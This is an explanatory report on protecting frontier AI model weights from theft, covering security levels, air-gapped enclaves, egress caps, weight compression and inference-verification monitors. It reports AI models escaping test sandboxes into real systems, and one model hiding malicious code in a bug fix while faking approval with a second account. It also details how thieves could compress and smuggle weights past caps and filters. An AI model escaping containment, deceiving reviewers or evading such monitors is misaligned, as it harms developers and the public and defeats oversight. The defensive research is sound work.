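On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not state hackers. Its sources were two people familiar with security reviews of the companies (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the US National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that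 neither is "even fully" at SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* had put the leading companies at roughly the same level.

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because an outside assessor cannot see many of the measures on RAND's lists, such as who can approve access to the weights, and may therefore give a company too little credit. The assessor could also give it too much credit by missing hidden weaknesses, such as a neglected backup.

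The objection would matter more if Anthropic claimed a higher level of security. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes an appendix on the security of its weights. As ai.rud.is summarises it, the current protections are meant to withstand criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate espionage. Anthropic says they are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. It says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop these attackers.

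The appendix lists ten controls, including approval by two people for access to the weights, hardware security keys, limits on outgoing bandwidth and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten and did not say which six. Publishing the caveats would help attackers, but without them readers cannot tell how good the controls are. An outside assessor with full access could tell, but would then have a list of the company's weak points.

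Anthropic's public plans suggest that the gap will not close soon. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap aims for a broad hardening of its systems by July 2027, and in October 2026 the company added the physical security of its data centres to that goal. The roadmap also says that AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its main security goal is due several months later. The company also says it cannot promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

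Better protection costs money. It could also slow development, according to Rosen, who says in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) that the companies would have to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. She wants the government to help with classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do a lot more and that the government should require it.

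These reports concern two companies. The people who told the Financial Times about the reviews did not rate other developers, whose weights may be better or worse protected.

### Insiders and cloud hosts in Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's current standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), is easily confused with RAND's SL3, which covers insiders more fully. Until May 2025, ASL-3 explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, according to the version history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that contains its safety commitments (Anthropic, 2026). On 14 May, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, and called the revision minor. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

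The change was larger than it sounds, because "sophisticated" described a person's access more than their skill. It covered anyone who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights, and these are the employees best placed to steal a model. A company that plans only for other insiders falls short of SL3 on this point by its own definition, regardless of what RAND was able to see.

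A related dispute concerns the cloud companies whose machines run Anthropic's models. Critics argued that a model is only as safe as the least secure data centre that holds it. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage, and these companies are large technology firms that build competing AI. The critics said the promise should therefore cover a team of spies inside one of these companies, and they doubted that Anthropic could stop such a team.

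An Anthropic employee replied that the company was highly protected against the attackers it had listed, but described this as a personal impression, not an official ruling. The employee read that list as including a host's employees who can physically access the machines but are not authorised to use the weights. The employee added that Anthropic would not necessarily dismiss a theft just because the attacker was out of scope.

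That reply means the commitment covers an ordinary data-centre technician, but it leaves open what happens if a host's management supports the theft or the technician works for a foreign government. A host controls the building, the hardware and much of the software, so the outcome in those cases depends on measures that Anthropic cannot fully check for itself. The *Risk Report* acknowledges part of this problem. According to ai.rud.is's summary, it says the company keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies in maturity.

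### Attacks run by AI

AI has changed what attackers can do with the small budgets in RAND's 2024 scale. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, with no human help. The designers had hardened the network and had not planted any way in, and both models did original security research to succeed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never taken over this network, and no model had beaten AISI's small, weakly defended test network until April 2026.

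RAND allowed its weakest attacker, the hobbyist, a budget of up to $1,000, which would pay for five such runs. The capable professional's $10,000 would pay for 59. In some ways, this comparison makes the attack look easier than it would be. No defenders were watching the network, a setup error had given the models extra access at the start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies for customers. The $168 also covers only one part of an operation, not the preparation beforehand or getting the data out afterwards. Even if these things raised the cost tenfold, it would still be under $1,700.

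Models have also broken into real systems. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases where Claude reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. RAND's experts had given a hobbyist the lowest possible score for finding and using an unknown flaw, but OpenAI's models did this without anyone asking them to attack those targets.

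AISI had a similar accident days later. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with internet access, and in ten of those runs models acted against real targets, according to ai.rud.is. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 mistakenly targeted a real open-source project. The model hid a malicious program inside a useful bug fix and used a second fake account to make the fix look approved. AISI says no harm resulted. This was an attempt to compromise a software supplier, and AI companies, like everyone else, use software like this project's.

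A criminal cannot simply buy the version of the model that AISI tested, because OpenAI's safeguards are supposed to block such use, but they can wait for an open model. If open models continue to trail by the four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking, one comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which was in use by September 2026, would be free to download in the first half of 2027. A state could get GPT-6 Astra sooner by stealing its weights, and could then use it to help steal the next model.

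Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, focuses less on new software flaws than on the whole course of an attack. Attackers with AI work faster, against more targets and with fewer people. For a developer at SL3, this may matter more than any single technique. Such a developer planned for attacks by perhaps ten skilled professionals working for months, and the number of such teams is limited. If one person with a few thousand dollars can do much of their work, the developer will face many more attackers of that strength, and the intelligence agencies it already could not stop will get stronger too.

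AI helps attackers much more with some methods than with others. It does little for someone who wants to bribe a researcher or plant a microphone in a conference room.

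## Keeping weights inside a secure facility

Developers have to protect a model's weights wherever they train, study or serve the model. They now do this mostly by controlling who can open the files and what software can run near them. A draft standard from March 2026 would go much further and keep the weights in shielded buildings with no internet connection.

### Controls already in use

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 new defences in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). They target six kinds of attack that cover the stages of a theft: getting in through an employee's device, a supplier, an office or a cloud server, then gaining wider permissions, and finally moving the data out.

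Two-party control makes the middle step harder. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A thief who has tricked one employee out of a password still lacks the key and the second person's approval. The control is weaker if two employees work together or if the second person approves every request out of habit.

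Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on employees' computers, a measure known as binary allowlisting. The company says that this, together with monitoring software, blocks less sophisticated malware. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that allowlisting is an SL4 measure in RAND's scheme, so Anthropic is ahead of its overall security level on this measure. A well-funded attacker would look for a flaw in a program already on the list.

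Anyone who can change the code used to train or serve a model may be able to make the servers send out its weights. Anthropic therefore requires engineers to cryptographically sign every change to its most sensitive code and to get extra reviews for some changes. Software checks the signatures again when it turns the source code into programs. This keeps outsiders from adding code, but an employee with a valid key can still sign a malicious change, which reviewers then have to catch. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, which saves time, but attackers can try to fool Claude into missing malicious code.

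A partner whose machines serve the model has to apply equivalent controls, including code review by several people and approval for access to deployed models. Limits on outgoing data are meant to slow a thief who gets past the other controls.

Some of Anthropic's controls had exceptions and bypasses when it announced them, and it listed "resolving and reducing" these among its next steps. About 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related jobs, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected to need.

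### A draft written with the most capable states in mind

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what stopping such a state might take. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. The project's participants include data-centre operators, chip providers and decision-makers from AI companies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft's acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though neither necessarily endorses all of it.

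The draft assumes the strongest type of attacker in RAND's classification, an OC5 operation with 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. It is meant mainly for a company close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a company would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. If they are right, the company could tolerate cutting the model off from customers.

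The text is an overlay, meaning a list of additions to an existing standard, here a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare. A company that followed all of it would still need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to adopt it within six months of deciding to. Preparation has to start now, because companies can't construct special buildings or develop a vetting programme in six months, and chip makers have to include security features before they finalise a design. A company can prepare without accepting the daily restrictions yet.

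### An isolated network with enclaves for the weights

Under the draft, development, training and internal use of the protected models take place on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. Attackers can't log in remotely, so they need a person, a device or a supplier to carry something across the gap. Engineers working on the network can't use cloud services or download software whenever they need it.

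Inside this network, Thiergart and colleagues put the weights in separate "Weight Enclaves". Any system that reads the weights directly has to be in an enclave, and it can run only code that has been tested and cryptographically signed. An intruder who reaches the wider research network therefore can't simply run a program in an enclave to copy the weights.

The same rule prohibits interactive coding in the enclaves. This would probably hurt interpretability research a lot, because a researcher studying the inside of a model couldn't look at a result, change a line of code and try again a few seconds later. Other work can move faster, because the draft allows AI models to write and run experiments on confined machines outside the enclaves without full human review of the code.

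| Use of the weights | Protection under the draft | What becomes slower or impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Training | An enclave at a single site, running only signed code | Fixing a failed run; spreading a run over several sites |
| Research on the model's internals | The same kind of enclave | Trying out new code |
| Use by staff and AI agents | Weights stay in the enclave; answers leave through a capped connection | Getting long outputs or large amounts of data out |
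| Serving the public | None, since the network has no public connections | Selling access to the protected model |

The last row would change an AI company's business the most. A company could sell access to its less dangerous models from ordinary data centres and keep the best one to itself. If it also put a copy of the best model on public servers, a thief would go after that copy and the enclave would achieve little. A year before the draft, Thiergart (2025) said in a talk, *Security*, that it was an open question whether a company could keep running models for users at all under SL5. The draft says it can do so internally.

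### Links between sites

AI companies' researchers often work far from the data centres. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said it would be extremely hard to get engineers to move to the desert to be near the machines. The draft lets the isolated network include distant offices, such as one in San Francisco, as long as every office meets the same building and staffing rules.

Traffic between sites has to pass through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers. The idea comes from the "Rule of Two" used by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. A spy who has found a flaw in one device, or bribed its manufacturer, still can't read the traffic. If an attacker had a 10% chance of defeating each device and the two were independent, the chance of defeating both would be 1%. Real devices may share components, in which case the second adds less protection.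 A secure encryptor should also shut off traffic when it fails, which makes links less reliable, and Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to build in backups.

The rules for enclaves are stricter. Each enclave must be within a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Staff have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives.

This is a serious problem for a developer that wants to train one model at several sites. In ordinary distributed training, groups of machines combine their results after every step to calculate one set of adjustments to the weights. There are about as many adjustments as weights. For a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, they would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, which fits on one large hard drive. A courier could carry the drive between sites, but the delay would be a problem. If each step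 took a minute and the courier came once a day, each site would take 1,440 steps before receiving the others' results.

Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by courier as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from trial and error. A fast network link would avoid the delay, but a link that could carry the adjustments could also carry the weights. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the strongest states, even with several encryptors. If nobody can, training across several sites may be infeasible at SL5, and a company would need one site large enough for the whole run.

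### Buildings that keep signals in

Computers leak information through radio emissions, sound and changes in their power use. To stop spies from collecting it, the draft adapts the US government's rules for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. All equipment on the isolated network must be in "Red Zones" with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals and a filtered power supply. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that prevent anyone from following them in.

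The racks that process the protected models get extra shielding that must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues also consider the possibility that an advanced AI model could send messages out by varying its hardware's emissions. They say that most defences against spies would also help against a misaligned model, but this version has no measures written specifically for one.

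Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls are banned from the Red Zones. The ban makes eavesdropping harder but rules out much of how AI companies work now. Data-centre builders have little guidance to follow on emissions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* reports that current standards rarely recommend sufficient control of them outside classified settings.

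The draft lets a company's own chief security officer certify that a building complies. The authors ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government certification. The officer's certification seems unlikely to satisfy an outsider, because the officer works for a company that may badly want to start using the building.

### Vetting and two-person access

Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by what they can access. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Employees at SenL-3 and above have to report foreign contacts. Those at SenL-4 and above also have to give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 face further restrictions that continue after they leave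 the company.

Only people at SenL-5 can enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people have to be present at all times. Operations on the weights also need two people's approval. An employee whom a spy has bribed, blackmailed or planted should therefore be unable to take the weights alone. These rules could require a great deal of labour, because every point of access to the isolated network is in a Red Zone. Taken literally, they mean that every researcher who uses the network needs either the highest clearance or a constant escort.

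The draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough. Companies can search only records the law lets them see, and an intelligence agency planting an employee would choose someone whose records look clean. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit monitoring at work. The draft mentions classified contracts, information-sharing with the government and new legislation as possible remedies.

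Ordinary government clearances wouldn't be enough by themselves. Thiergart said in 2025 that they take too long for the AI industry, and that many technical staff who may be irreplaceable are not US citizens. Nevo suggests changing employment law to allow deeper checks on staff, with the rules for American nuclear plants as a precedent.

Vetting also creates sensitive records that need protecting. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, recalls that Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including the kind of information people give on the SF-86, such as debts and past relationships. If an AI company kept similar files, a spy who stole them could use them to blackmail its most trusted staff.

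Senior managers are insiders too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once models can automate research, developers have controls that stop even the chief executive from bypassing the rules on using those models. Requiring two people to approve access helps only if the second person can safely refuse a senior manager.

### Suppliers, chips and training data

An air gap does not help if the equipment is compromised before it arrives. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose designs Chinese hackers stole by breaking into less secure companies in the project and working their way to others. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to keep an inventory of suppliers, pass security requirements on to subcontractors, and inspect critical hardware with X-rays and electrical tests. They also want buyers to prefer components that several suppliers can provide,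 which is difficult with AI chips because few companies make them.

Buyers would test a sample of the AI chips to check that their security features work. Sampling is good at finding a bad batch but poor at finding a few altered chips. If one chip in 1,000 has been altered, testing 100 gives less than a 10% chance of including an altered one, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 tests. Suitable chips will also take a long time to become available, because the draft requires them to protect the weights even from the computer they are attached to, and commercial chips don't yet do this fully.

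Training data is also a supply that attackers can tamper with. They might publish text that teaches a model a hidden behaviour or hijacks an AI agent that reads it. Under the draft, all outside data waits in a separate staging area while software scans it, and people review what the software flags. This delays every new dataset, and reviewers may be able to check only a sample.

The draft requires a filter, but acknowledges that today's best detectors are insufficient against the sophisticated attackers it was written for and that solving the problem will take research breakthroughs. Isolation still limits the damage, since a hijacked model inside the facility has no internet connection to send anything through.

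### Why ideas are harder to protect

Most of these measures work because the weights are a large file that few people need to handle. RAND's SL2 already requires developers to keep weights on servers and off laptops. Algorithmic insights are different, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found when they extended RAND's framework to them with the help of 20 experts. Developers can't confine these insights to servers, because researchers have to know them to do their jobs.

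The study lists 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights. A spy can look over a researcher's shoulder on a train, get him talking about his work or approach him after he leaves the company. The experts were most worried about human spying and careless talk, and they thought even amateurs could exploit former employees or badly configured systems. A company's own AI assistant can also leak insights if it has read all the code and answers questions from someone cleared for only part of it.

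Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it, the main defence. At level 2 of their scale, teams informally limit sensitive research to those who need it. Level 3 adds formal lists of who can know what. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a planted employee should learn about only one area. At level 5, nobody can work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

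The higher levels intrude heavily on employees' lives. At Level 4, employees must report their relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and take compulsory holidays, during which a stand-in might notice something odd. They are also given slightly different false details, so that a leak reveals who was responsible. Level 5 bans remote work on insights and adds living quarters on site.

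Compartments also interfere with research directly, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Thiergart thought that the extreme compartmentalisation used in US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. The experts in RAND's study mostly agreed that strong security required very costly measures, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielded rooms essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were necessary.

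A company doesn't have to protect its weights and its insights equally. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a company that chooses level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. This seems a reasonable compromise for most companies today, given how readily researchers change employers. It makes less sense for a company whose AI does most of its research, since its newest methods could be worth more than any single model. Such a company might also keep its methods secret more easily, if fewer people needed to know them.

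### Cost and government help

Nobody has a good estimate of what SL5 would cost. Ladish guessed in 2024 that it might take a third of an AI company's budget, but said his figure wasn't well calibrated. Nevo estimates that full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. He wants the government to own them and run them in partnership with companies, like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. He would start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, these sites could also hold a model that turns out to be dangerous after training.

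Nevo doubts that companies will pay for this themselves, because they would bear only part of the harm from an attack. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind rivals that don't.

Anthropic has since made a similar argument about its own commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't implement the required protections, but that it now argues some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. In the current version, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry once AI can automate research, but says it can't commit to this alone. The task force wants security one level higher in the same situation.

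Governments can supply some things that companies can't buy. Thiergart and colleagues note that the NSA certifies better encryption devices than those in their draft, but only the government and its contractors can get them. In her talk, Thiergart proposed rewarding secure companies with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules.

So far, the US government has mostly written guidance. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes a draft NIST publication on protecting AI data centres, which follows from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. At a workshop hosted by NIST (2026) in July, Thiergart presented the SL5 overlay, a RAND researcher presented an SL3 standard, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation presented its own framework. Companies currently at or just below SL3 could use the RAND standard much sooner than the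 SL5 overlay.

### Whether SL5 is attainable

*Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that designing the strongest possible system without regard for cost or staff will lead to more inaction. The essay recommends starting with models that companies use only internally, such as versions without safeguards and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Few people need to use these models, and they need no public connection, so stronger security would disrupt less work. Companies could also learn which security rules their staff can tolerate.

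Anthropic has become more optimistic about isolation. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and was running tasks in it to measure how much productivity was lost. It planned to run models for use in isolated environments soon. The October update gives no figures for the lost productivity, and the company had given little attention to physical security to match. The SL5 team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies, according to MATS, a research training programme.

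These trials make the air gap look more practical than it did in the spring. They provide little evidence about the other hard parts, which are vetting staff, obtaining suitable chips and screening data.

Even if everything works, a secure facility may open too late. To explain why SL5 is urgent, Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might build its successors within one to two years. On either forecast, a facility that opens in 2029 would miss the first models it was meant to protect. Thiergart said in 2025 that the effort was probably about three years behind but could still make attacks much more expensive, which is a more realistic aim for the next two years.

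## Limiting how much data can leave

A developer that cannot move its best model into an isolated building can still cap how much data leaves the model's servers in a given period. Ryan Greenblatt argued for this cap, called an egress limit, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Most secrets that hackers want, such as emails and source code, are small files. Model weights take up terabytes, far more than the text a model writes for its customers. A low enough cap would therefore let the model's answers out but not its weights, even if a hacker controlled the servers completely, as long as the hacker could not change the cap.

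Greenblatt had an economic reason to expect the answers to stay small enough. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per weight. If customers want far more text than that from the model, the developer would gain more by spending the money on training a better one. He concluded that a company's best model would probably send out, over its lifetime, at most a few orders of magnitude more data than its weights contain, and that compression might eliminate the difference.

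*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) guesses that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about a terabyte in size. A commenter estimated one to ten terabytes of text per data centre per day, and one to ten terabytes for the weights. If these guesses are roughly right, a busy service sends out as much data every day as its model contains, so a cap can delay a theft but cannot rule it out. Greenblatt himself gave only a 25% chance that a cap could cheaply force thieves to break in physically, but a 60% chance that upload limits and compression would be a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee.

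### How long a theft would take

Suppose the weights have size *S* and the thief can compress them by a factor of *c*. The cap allows an amount *B* of outgoing data each day, and the thief can use a fraction *a* of it. The number of days the theft takes is then

*T* = *S* / (*c* · *a* · *B*)

The formula gives these times for weights of 4 terabytes and a cap of 100 gigabytes a day. The last column uses an illustrative 1% chance each day that the developer notices the theft.

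| Compression (*c*) | Share of the cap used (*a*) | Time to steal the weights | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 days | 67% |
| 16 | 1 | 2.5 days | 98% |
| 16 | 0.01 | 250 days | 8% |

A thief who compressed the model well and used the whole cap could finish over a weekend, but customers would get no answers in that time, and somebody would notice. A thief who wants to stay hidden has to leave most of the traffic alone. Redwood Research expects that creating large amounts of fake traffic, or altering real answers without making them worse, would be hard to keep up for long. At 1% of the cap, the theft takes more than eight months. By then an open model would probably have caught up, since AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for hacking.

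*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* distinguishes thefts that finish before anyone can respond, thefts that last days or weeks, and thefts so slow that the model is out of date when they end. A cap on outgoing data mostly rules out the first kind. To make every theft slow, the developer also has to reduce the share of traffic a thief can use.

The cap has to apply to all copies of the model combined. If ten data centres each allow 100 gigabytes a day, a thief inside all of them can take a tenth of the weights from each and finish in four days instead of 40.

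### How far a thief can compress the weights

Companies already compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually by storing each weight with fewer bits. A thief can compress a model further, because the stolen copy doesn't have to work straight away. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tested this by severely compressing open models, restoring them to full size and briefly retraining them to repair the damage.

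The best result was for Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights. It was compressed from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. It then scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5% for the original model. Random weights given the same retraining scored about 26%, roughly the same as guessing, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights. The paper calls the compression 16-fold, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is nearly 14-fold.

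Qwen2-7B, a larger model in the same family, did much worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, and it still lost five percentage points at three bits. It had only a twentieth as much retraining, which may explain part of the loss. The paper also suggests that Llama-3-70B might be compressed 160-fold, but this is based on how closely the restored weights matched the originals, and nobody tested whether the restored model could still answer questions.

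A cautious defender can therefore reasonably plan for sixteen-fold compression, though nobody has shown it for a frontier model. The figure also depends on the developer storing 16 bits per weight. Kimi K3 uses about four, so compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight would shrink the file only 3.5 times. If the 4 terabytes in the example were already stored at about four bits per weight, a thief using the whole cap would need about eleven days instead of two and a half.

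The paper reports tests of three defences. Training a model so that its weights were harder to compress raised the thief's cost by only 3–10%. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together, was less effective than hoped because a thief can convert the pieces to a standard arrangement. Rebuilding one layer this way was easy, but rebuilding a whole model was much harder.

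The third defence was a hidden watermark recording when and where a particular copy of the model was used. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived modest retraining, although the paper did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark could help a developer find out which server a stolen copy came from, but it can't stop the theft.

### Compressing the answers

The developer can also compress the answers, which allows a lower cap. Greenblatt's design has an inner data centre, which holds the valuable model, and an outer one, which serves customers. Both hold a copy of a weaker model that nobody would mind losing. The inner data centre sends the outer one only the information that the weaker model needs to reconstruct the answer.

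This relies on arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for data that is easier to predict. A token to which the weaker model assigns probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of 50% takes one bit and one with a probability of 99% takes about 0.015. The customer's question doesn't need to be sent back out, because the outer data centre already has it.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how much this method compresses real conversations with chatbots. With Mistral-7B, an open model, as the predictor, the compressed text was 18% of its original size. Adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on the topic of the conversation, reduced this to 9%. Software that chose the adapter from the customer's question alone did almost as well, at 10%.

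Reducing the data further changes what the customer receives. When the researchers asked Claude Opus to rewrite its answers to competition maths problems as briefly as possible, the compressed text was 3% to 4% of the original size. They checked whether the answers were correct, but not whether they were clear or useful to a learner.

Their most extreme method sends yes/no answers instead of text. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, attempts a problem and asks the larger Opus ten yes/no questions about its attempt. Opus's answers take up ten bits in total, and Haiku uses them to try again. Haiku then solved 23–72% of the problems that it had got wrong but Opus could solve on easier tests, and 7–38% on harder ones.

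These figures overstate what the ten bits achieve. Opus had the correct solution when it answered, which it would not have in real use. Haiku also improved when it answered its own questions. On school maths problems, it recovered 19% by itself and 23% with Opus's help. On programming problems, it recovered 36% and 38%, and on one set of competition problems it did better alone. Most of the gain seems to come from Haiku rechecking its work.

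*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* calculates how long stealing a one-terabyte model would take under each method, on a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day. The times are for a thief who uses the whole cap and doesn't compress the weights. The last column divides these times by 16.

| How the developer compresses answers | Time to steal the weights | Time if the thief compresses 16-fold |
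|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| Small open model | 5 days | 7.5 hours |
| Small model with adapters | 10 days | 15 hours |
| Brief rewriting as well | 20 days | 30 hours |
| Yes/no questions, if they worked reliably | 250 days | 16 days |

The thief's compression roughly cancels out the developer's. Even the best method that keeps the text unchanged leaves the developer slightly worse off than if neither side compressed anything. That method would still be worth using, because without it a thief could finish the theft in an hour and a half. It also poses an engineering problem, because the two copies of the weaker model must calculate exactly the same probabilities, and tiny differences between machines can garble the rest of a message.

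Developers can also avoid sending some data. In Greenblatt's design, researchers who use the model heavily work on machines beside the data centre, which have their own limit on outgoing data. If a model writes several candidate answers, only the chosen one has to leave the data centre. The model's private reasoning can also stay there unless a monitor flags it for review.

### Checking that the declared model wrote the answers

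A developer can also look for stolen data in the traffic. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed having a second language model flag text that seemed too improbable to be an ordinary answer. The developer could tolerate many false alarms by letting through a limited amount of flagged text each day. At 100 megabytes a day, 2 terabytes of weights would take 20,000 days to leave. But a capable thief could hide data in answers that still read naturally, which the filter would not flag.

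*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a stricter check. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the developer records the question, the answer and the seed, a separate trusted server can run the same model on them and see whether it picks the same tokens. If somebody has altered the answer, its tokens should differ from the server's.

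Honest runs sometimes give different answers too, because computers round numbers as they calculate. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and if two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks. To allow for this, the paper scores each token by how likely an honest run would be to produce it and accepts those that score above a threshold.

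The rule also limits how much data a thief can hide. At a point in an answer where the checker would accept only one token, the thief can send nothing, and where it would accept two, the thief can send at most one bit. In the paper's experiments, only about 2% of positions had more than one acceptable token. If each of those had two, a thief could send an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 16 bits without the checker.

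The researchers tested the method on 500 real chatbot prompts and four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left less than 0.5% of the original capacity, which would stretch a one-day theft to more than 200 days. They calculated the remaining capacity as an upper bound from honest answers and did not stage an attack. They give a false alarm rate below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a large difference for the people who would have to investigate alarms on a service with billions of tokens a day.

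The trusted server can check a random sample of messages instead of all of them. If 1% of messages carry stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of these, though the server still has to recognise it. For the same chance of including at least 100, the sample has to be 12,460. Checking an answer is also several times faster than writing it, since the model can process the finished text in one pass.

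This method works only if the thief doesn't control certain parts of the system. The checking server must be uncompromised, the logs must be complete, and nobody outside the check can know in advance which answers it will sample. A thief who can choose the random seeds can send information through that choice. The method also assumes that no data escapes by other routes, such as the timing of messages. The checking server also holds a copy of the weights, but it needs to send out little more than its verdicts, so a developer can cap its traffic very tightly.

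### Monitoring continuously without constant false alarms

A test that rarely raises a false alarm in a single check will raise them regularly when a company runs it all day. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 100 independent checks have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Loosening the test would reduce false alarms but would help a patient thief who alters only a little of each answer.

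*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a monitor that combines weak evidence from many answers while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%, however long it runs.

It first measures how often honest answers contain differences of various sizes. A difference means little if two tokens were nearly tied, but is suspicious if the expected token was far ahead. Counting answers with any difference would be useless, because 41–87% of honest answers had at least one.

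The monitor then keeps a score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by 1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*). *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* sets how strongly the score reacts. The monitor chooses *λ* using only earlier answers. If *q* is 0.1 and *λ* is 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and an ordinary one halves it. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to rise.

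By Ville's inequality, such a score has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching 200, the level at which the monitor raises the alarm. The researchers allow another 0.5% for errors in the initial measurements, giving 1% in total. The full monitor averages seven of these scores, each for a different size of difference.

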